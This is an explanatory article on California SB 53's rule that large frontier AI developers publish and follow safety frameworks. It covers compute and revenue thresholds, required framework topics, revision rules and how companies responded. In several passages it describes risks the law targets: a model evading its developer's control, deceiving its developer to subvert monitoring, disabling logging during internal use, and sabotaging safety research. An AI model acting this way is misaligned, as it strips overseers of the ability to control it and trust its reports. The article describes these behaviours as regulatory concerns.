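# California SB 53's requirement that large frontier developers publish safety frameworks

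## Which companies and models does the requirement cover, and why was it enacted?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and manage the risk that their most powerful models will contribute to a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and the requirement, section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must address but leaves the substance to the company, and it sets no minimum level of safety for models. A company that departs from its own framework can face civil penalties.

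Several large developers had published such safety policies before any law required it. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature called this an industry best practice but judged that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Lawmakers also wanted the law to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Most of the law's definitions serve that goal of sparing smaller companies, which is also where the law has had problems.

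### From SB 1047 to SB 53

A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, which passed both chambers in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to run safety tests, be able to shut a model down promptly and undergo yearly outside audits, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The Attorney General could have demanded the auditor's unredacted report, as the bill's digest on the legislation tracker LegiPlex shows. The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, contrasts this with SB 53's focus on developers alone. In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected, among other things, that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public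 a false sense of security.

That year he also convened a group of AI researchers and policy experts, according to his *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025, and its approach is known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late rules may leave people exposed to serious harm. A transparency law is a middle course. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use the results to decide what to require next.

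On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced amendments that added this approach to SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), described the amended bill as the nation's first transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, Assembly amendments of 5 September then added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the law's formal name.

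By then lawmakers had narrowed the bill. Among other changes, they had raised the revenue threshold for large developers and dropped a requirement for independent audits. A California State Assembly committee analysis attributed the changes to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blamed lobbying by the technology industry. The legal blog Inside Global Tech, in *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), stressed instead that the Act largely adopts the working group's recommendations. Both accounts fit the sequence of events, since the transparency design followed from the June report and lawmakers narrowed the bill afterwards in response to objections. In his signing statement, Newsom also said he wanted the law to serve as a blueprint beyond California because there was no comprehensive federal policy.

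### The compute test and the revenue test

The requirement to publish a safety framework applies to "large frontier developers", companies that exceed both the computing power and revenue thresholds defined in § 22757.11.

The compute threshold applies to foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. This includes the models behind general chatbots but not a program that only analyzes X-rays. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic calculations). Engineers commonly estimate the operations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes. A model with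 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold.

The total includes pretraining and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If the company in the example uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total comes to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model. Without this rule, a company could keep its model outside the definition by stopping the first run just under the threshold and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

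A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has begun to train one. The law therefore covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The definition refers to computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a firm making light adjustments to someone else's model does not have to count the original developer's computing power as its own. The wording leaves some doubt, because the counting rule includes "the original training run" without specifying whose.

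A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million, from AI or any other source, in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controlling owner with it.

Three invented companies show how the tests combine.

| Company | Training operations, largest model | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Status | Framework required? |
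|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 × 10^25 in pretraining + 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning = 1.1 × 10^26 | $300 million + $400 million from its parent = $700 million | Large frontier developer | Yes |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Frontier developer | No |
| Cedar | 6 × 10^25 | $30 billion | Neither | No |

Alder crosses both thresholds only because later training counts toward its compute and its parent company's revenue is added to its own. Birch has the largest model of the three but does not need a framework. It must still publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Birch would need a framework if a company with large revenue bought it. Cedar has no duties under these provisions, however capable its models are, until it begins a training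 run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of a company's resources. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars from investors but sells almost nothing does not have to publish a framework, although it could easily afford to write one.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident

A framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the statute defines more narrowly than everyday speech would. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying, damaging or losing property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident a frontier model must be doing one of these things:

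- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Many harms fall outside the definition. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion, but none would come near the threshold on its own. A cyberattack that a human closely directs, using the model as a tool, does not meet the second item on the list, even if it causes billions of dollars in damage. The statute also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm caused by a model in combination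 with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Frontier developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the parameters set by training), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. Theft that injures no one is therefore not reportable under this provision. The second is loss of control of a frontier model that results in death or bodily injury. The third is any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic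 risk.

All of these definitions depend on the term "frontier model", so none of them applies to a model trained with fewer operations than the threshold.

### Whether the compute line still finds the frontier

Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point that day and said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

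The figure is relevant to SB 53 because it covers more than pretraining. McCandlish clarified that it includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic's count therefore agrees with the statute's on the main components. The two could still differ when one model is built from another. The statute requires a developer that continues training an earlier model to add the earlier run to the total, and McCandlish's clarification does not settle whether Anthropic adds it. Developers can also use a large model to produce training material for a smaller one, and the statute's counting rule does not expressly address the operations the large model uses to do this.

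If the two counts do match, the law most likely still covers Anthropic itself. A company needs only one frontier model to be a frontier developer, and "most" implies that some Claude models passed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models did. Unreleased models also count.

The effect on individual models is much larger. A framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models, so the law does not require Anthropic's to cover a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic could also release that model without the transparency report. If Anthropic lost control of the model and it injured someone, the law would encourage a report to the state but not require one. Anthropic may choose to treat all its models alike, but that coverage would come from company policy, which lawmakers in 2025 had found insufficient.

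The gap is likely to widen, because better training methods reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods that arrived in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If so, a model of equal ability now needs roughly 10^26 operations, which is the law's threshold, and one more improvement would put it below. McCandlish expects capabilities to rise faster as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even without much larger training runs. A company with Cedar's revenue could eventually reach the frontier and still have no obligations under SB 53.

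McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had already left a 2026 incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks the law's failure to cover that year's OpenAI hack was a mistake.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, a tenth of the present one. McCandlish says the change might burden Anthropic more than most rivals, since the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. The investor David Sacks attacked the 10^25 threshold in October, when it appeared in a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's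 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is weaker against SB 53, because if California lowered its compute threshold and kept its revenue threshold, a start-up with $80 million in revenue would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents but still wouldn't need a framework.

The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Section 22757.14, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the law should change what it counts as a frontier model, a frontier developer or a large frontier developer, and how. The definition of large frontier developer is meant to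 reach "well-resourced" developers, so the department could propose a measure other than revenue. However, the department can only make recommendations, and changing the revenue threshold would take a new act of the Legislature.

The statute also requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, along with the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that let a company know before training whether the law will apply, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria can conflict, as they do for a compute threshold, which is simple and lets developers tell in advance whether they will cross it because they plan their training budgets. Outsiders have trouble verifying it because laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret, and the outside estimates for Claude were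 too high. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more models without making compute any easier to verify. A test of what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but a company cannot be sure of the result until it has trained the model.

Ziosi and colleagues list the question of which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On that view, the compute threshold is a bigger problem than occasional missed filings, because the state has no right to a transparency report on models below it. Newsom's administration has since proposed a wider reach. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends baseline standards that the state would set for all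 AI companies to follow.

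## What must a safety framework contain, and when must it be updated?

Under subdivision (a) of *California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025), a large frontier developer must write, implement and comply with a framework for its frontier models, and must "clearly and conspicuously publish" it.

To write a framework, a company has to put its procedures into a document. The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so unwritten procedures don't count. To implement the framework, the company has to put those procedures into operation, for example by building the tests and appointing people to run them. To comply with it, the company has to follow the procedures each time they apply. If a company sets up a promised review board but releases a model without consulting it, the company has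 implemented that part of its framework but has not complied with it. The company must also publish the framework on its own website, where readers can easily find it, and not just send a copy to the state.

Publishing the framework lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. The company must also follow its framework, so the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't.

### The ten topics

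Subdivision (a) requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics. A framework that covers all ten but describes weak measures may still comply, because SB 53 sets no capability threshold, test or minimum safeguard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill became law, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. In the committee's reading, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

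**Standards and best practices.** The framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and best practices that the industry agrees on. The law does not name specific ones, so the company decides which are relevant and how much of each to adopt.

**Thresholds, mitigations and review.** Three of the topics cover the steps from testing a model to releasing it. The company must describe how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. One threshold might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. A company may set several tiers. It must also describe how it applies mitigations, such as filters that block dangerous requests, based on the test results. Finally, it must explain how it reviews the results and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding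 whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

Deploying means letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so they can evaluate it does not count. The law does not define "extensively", and it does not require a company to hold back a model when the review goes badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a system already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. A company would have such a duty only if its own framework included one.

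**Third-party assessment.** A framework must cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well mitigations work. CSIS reads this as leaving outside evaluation optional, while Illinois's SB 315 makes it mandatory. Lawmakers also dropped a provision from SB 53 for independent audits starting in 2030. A company can therefore probably meet this requirement by explaining that it does its own testing. California has since passed SB 813, which creates a class of government-credentialed auditors, but as Moses notes, it doesn't require developers to hire one.

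**Security of model weights.** The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by outsiders or the company's own staff. "Unreleased" most naturally refers to the weights themselves, so the requirement would cover a model that the public can use through a website while its weights stay on the company's servers. The law does not specify how capable an attacker the defenses should stop.

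**Incidents and internal governance.** A company must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. These can be hard to identify. For example, a model might deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, and people outside the company are unlikely to notice first. The company must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its procedures. The law does not require a particular arrangement, so the company could give the final decision on a release to a safety committee, the board or the chief executive.

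**Internal use.** The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. For instance, a model that writes much of a company's code might disable the logging staff use to check its work. According to the committee analysis, the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model. The company still chooses how closely to monitor a model it uses internally and what access to give it.

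**Revisions.** The company must describe how it revisits and updates its framework, including any events that trigger an update. It must also explain how it decides whether it has modified a model substantially enough to require a new transparency report. This gives the company considerable influence over when it must publish one. If its framework counts only a new pretraining run as a substantial modification, the company could add months of reinforcement learning to a released model and argue that it doesn't have to publish a new report.

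### A precise clause and a vague one

Suppose that Alder, the invented company that crossed both of the law's thresholds, is writing about biological weapons. It could write this:

> Before we deploy a frontier model, 40 people without biology training will attempt a test protocol with the model's help, and 40 others will attempt it with only web search. If the first group completes at least 20% more steps, we will not deploy the model until an outside team finds that our safeguards block at least 99% of the team's attempts to obtain dangerous help.

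Or it could write this:

> We assess whether our models could give meaningful help with biological weapons, and we apply the safeguards we consider appropriate before deployment.

Suppose that the first group completes 25% more steps, the outside team finds that the safeguards block 97% of its attempts, and Alder deploys the model anyway. Under the precise clause, Alder has broken its framework, and the state can prove it with the two figures. Under the vague clause, Alder has probably complied, because it made an assessment and applied safeguards that it considered appropriate. To show a breach, the state would need evidence that Alder did not consider them appropriate. The vague clause would not even have required Alder to run the trial or bring in the outside team.

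The state could instead argue that the vague clause fails to describe *how* Alder defines its thresholds, which would make the document itself deficient. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study, called it legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make as it implements the law.

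Until it does, a company takes on more legal risk by making specific promises than by making general ones. ARI has also warned that ambiguous wording in a framework could let a company put deployment first.

### Should companies write their own rules?

ARI's broader objection is that SB 53 does not require commitments to be adequate. ARI says the law would let a large company write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. That is probably an overstatement, since the definition of a framework calls for protocols to manage, assess and mitigate those risks, and a company with no protocols would struggle to meet it. Most of the objection still stands, however, because a company with weak protocols could meet the definition.

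Defenders of the design reply that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), published while the Legislature was considering SB 53, argued that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

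This is a good argument against putting a test like Alder's into a statute. Lawmakers might learn little about next year's models from a trial with 40 novices and a web search, and changing the test would take another act of the Legislature. The argument is weaker against a general duty to act reasonably, because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. ARI favored such a duty and pointed to New York's RAISE Act. The version legislators had passed by then required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. But a company might not learn what "reasonable" means until a court decides, whereas it knows in advance what is in its own framework.

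In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic wrote that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. It asked for independent evaluation of developers' risk reports and for government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. The recommendations that the California governor's office released in November 2026 would likewise require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Neither proposal requires writing a single permanent test into law, because outside evaluators could change their methods as models change.

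### Reviewing and changing a framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it may conclude after a review that nothing needs to change.

If a company materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company may weaken its commitments as well as strengthen them, and it does not need state approval or a public comment period. ARI and Anthropic each accurately describe part of this rule. ARI objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, even at the expense of public safety, while Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the law prevents companies from abandoning their commitments quietly.

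The statute does not settle which version of a framework governs during the 30 days a developer has to publish a change. Suppose Alder lowers its safeguard requirement from 99% to 95% on 1 March, deploys the model that blocks 97% of attempts on 5 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. Alder could argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release and published the change on time. The state could answer that the law requires a company to comply with its published framework, which still required 99% on 5 March.

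SB 53 also does not define "material modification" or require the company to list what it changed. To measure how much the second omission could matter, *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and compared the changes with the companies' own accounts of them. The study counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its trigger or the strength of the obligation.

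Under Zhu's strict standard, the companies failed to identify 64% of material changes in their accounts. That figure includes cases where a company mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, without revealing what had changed or in which direction. The figure was 30% when he counted only changes that a company did not mention even in general terms. On the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because an AI system did the first round of coding and no other person coded the changes independently of him.

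Even so, his results show a gap in the rule. A company can publish a sincere justification for a new framework without mentioning that it removed a particular test. A reader could still find the removal by comparing the two versions line by line, if the old one is still available. Zhu recommends requiring a list of changes. A marked-up copy showing every edit, which Anthropic has published for several revisions of its policy, also solves most of the problem, although it does not distinguish important edits from trivial ones.

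### Transparency reports and internal-use summaries

The framework sets out what a company plans to do. Two other documents provide evidence of what it did with particular models.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For developers below the revenue threshold, the report contains only basic facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four further matters:

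- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfill the framework for that model.

A company can put all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that developers often release with a model.

These summaries partly make up for vague frameworks. If Alder adopts the vague clause and does very little testing, readers should be able to tell from its report how little it did. But the law does not require the full results, and the first item covers only assessments conducted under the framework, so a company that commits to few assessments will have few to summarize.

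Transparency reports also do not cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and sends to the office in writing. The statute does not say that the office has to approve the alternative schedule.

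Earlier versions of the bill would have made risk assessments for internally used models public. Lawmakers replaced that with confidential summaries, which companies submit to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure portal, according to the office's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The office's annual public reports on critical safety incidents, which begin in 2027, do not have to include anything from the summaries. The statute does not expressly allow the office to demand the full assessment behind a summary.

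Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still objected to the arrangement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they considered reporting every three months unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information. The version they were criticizing already allowed another reasonable schedule, which weakens their first objection. The second is harder to dismiss because a collection of summaries from every large developer would be an attractive target.

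### What a company may redact

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The business groups would have preferred a rule that never required companies to disclose such information.

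The company initially decides which redactions are necessary. Alder would have a strong case for removing the steps of its biological test protocol, because they could help someone build a weapon. It would have a weaker case for removing the 99% figure, and without that figure the public could not tell whether Alder had kept its promise. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. Section 22757.12 does not require it to give that information to the state automatically, but the Attorney General could seek it in an investigation or lawsuit.

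## How does the law change the frameworks that companies already had?

Companies began publishing safety policies for their most advanced models two years before SB 53 passed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined the safeguards for near-term models in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned more.

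OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework within a few months. In the first version, OpenAI limited the development and release of models according to their risk and set up a Safety Advisory Group to oversee decisions. Google DeepMind became the third company with such a policy when it published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

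In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counts twelve companies that have published one, so at least eight of the twenty signatories have not. That supports the Legislature's finding that reporting was uneven. In the same finding, lawmakers called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 made reporting mandatory but standardized only the topics that companies must cover.

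### What companies published

In December 2025, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that it wrote for SB 53 and also uses to comply with other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic has kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

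Anthropic's compliance framework and its scaling policy cover overlapping but different sets of risks. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists cyber offense among the risks in the compliance framework but not among the scaling policy's capability thresholds. It lists automated research and development, meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers, only under the scaling policy.

OpenAI also chose a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the requirement took effect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on a legal compute threshold. This voluntary policy can therefore cover a capable model trained with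 too little computing power for SB 53 to apply.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a simpler route. It had a policy called the Risk Management Framework, and two days before the requirement took effect it issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI (2025) states in the document that it complies with SB 53 and reprints the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

Meta originally wrote its Frontier AI Framework in line with the Seoul commitments. In April 2026, it published a second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's announcement of the update, presents it as more rigorous and does not mention SB 53. However, some of the new text closely resembles the law's requirements. In the new version, Meta commits to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, send summaries to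 the relevant authorities "as appropriate", and explain its redactions.

Meta also specifies how much a released model must change before it needs a new report, which SB 53 leaves to each company. Its triggers include a substantial increase in computing power, crossing a risk threshold, and new tools that materially increase dangerous capabilities. Under those rules, Meta would struggle to argue that months of further reinforcement learning did not require a new report.

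Google DeepMind also updated its policy. The overview of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes protocols for severe risks and connects them to Google's AI Principles. The update alone does not establish which document Google would rely on if California questioned its compliance.

| Company | Document | Date | Relation to the earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Separate legal document; Responsible Scaling Policy stays voluntary |
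| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Separate legal document; Preparedness Framework continues |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025; another version effective 30 June 2026 | Existing policy, revised and renamed |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 8 April 2026 | Existing policy, revised and renamed |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Existing policy, revised |

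### Promises outside the legal document

If a company has two documents, a promise that appears only in the voluntary one may not be enforceable under SB 53.

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer, promises "appropriate safeguards" in its legal framework and, in a voluntary policy, safeguards that block 99% of attempts to obtain dangerous help. It then releases a model whose safeguards block 97%. Alder would say that it followed the only document the law covers. The Attorney General could reply that the statute defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the voluntary policy fits this definition whatever Alder calls it. The statute does not clearly resolve the dispute. Its reference to "a" framework favors Alder, but it does not expressly let a company choose which of its safety protocols count.

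The state would have a better argument if the legal document relied on the voluntary one. OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides to deploy models. A court might treat that appendix as part of the legal framework. The same reasoning would be harder to extend to the whole Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as going beyond legal requirements in places.

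The difference matters in practice because the voluntary document can be more specific. Under the Preparedness Framework, a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk can trigger particular safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI and a watchdog disagreed in February 2026 about when the rating triggers those safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers of cyber capability but does not assign a fixed set of safeguards to each. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The second promise does constrain OpenAI, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

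Voluntary policies still have some legal effect. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, even if the statements aren't about the framework the law requires. If Alder falsely announced that its model had met the 99% standard, the state could sue, unless Alder had made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Alder would face less legal risk if it missed the standard and disclosed that.

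Companies also have good reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. They can use the voluntary policy to try a new kind of test, or to cover risks outside the statute's definition, without creating a legal obligation. If everything in it were enforceable, companies would probably never write some of it down.

### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, covers company policies just before the law took effect. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic received the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

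An aviation-style standard is demanding for such a young field, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural. They therefore also compared the frameworks with that of a hypothetical company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, especially in governance, where the hypothetical company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

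Some of the weaknesses directly affect enforcement. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a significant step, such as pausing development.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. They show whether a commitment was present rather than how well it would work, and assigning them involved judgment. A low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check a company than that the company is unsafe.

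By July 2026 the frameworks had become fuller. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The timing is consistent with regulation having led companies to write more, but it does not separate California's effect from Europe's.

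Numerical thresholds do not guarantee a high standard either. xAI's December 2025 framework allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The state could easily have checked the MASK condition, but a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% would have met it.

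### Does the law encourage companies to promise less?

SB 53 makes companies' existing commitments enforceable, and specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A company may therefore choose vaguer wording or move its most specific commitments, which are the ones most worth enforcing, into a voluntary policy.

The small fine suggests that this incentive is modest. The maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue, given the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Fines for repeated violations could add up, however, and a company's lawyers may worry more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

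A company can also change its framework. Nolan reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's minimum standard as very low because a company need only choose a plan, be honest about it and change it when necessary. An ambitious promise is therefore less risky for the company, which can withdraw it before a release that would break it, but also less valuable to the public.

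Defenders of the law can answer that a company can't quietly withdraw a promise in its legally required framework, because it must publish and justify material changes within 30 days. This gives employees, customers, journalists and legislators a chance to object. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, described the law's transparency measures as "evidence-generating", and a public justification is useful evidence even if it persuades nobody. But the rule doesn't require a company to explain why it weakened a separate voluntary policy.

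Anthropic's 24 February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of both arguments. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". The Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse part of the revision.

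Anthropic said it made the revision because tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed its capability thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. SB 53's penalties are a poor explanation for the revision. Anthropic did not mention them as a reason, and it had designated a different document for compliance two months earlier, so loosening the scaling policy would have brought little legal benefit.

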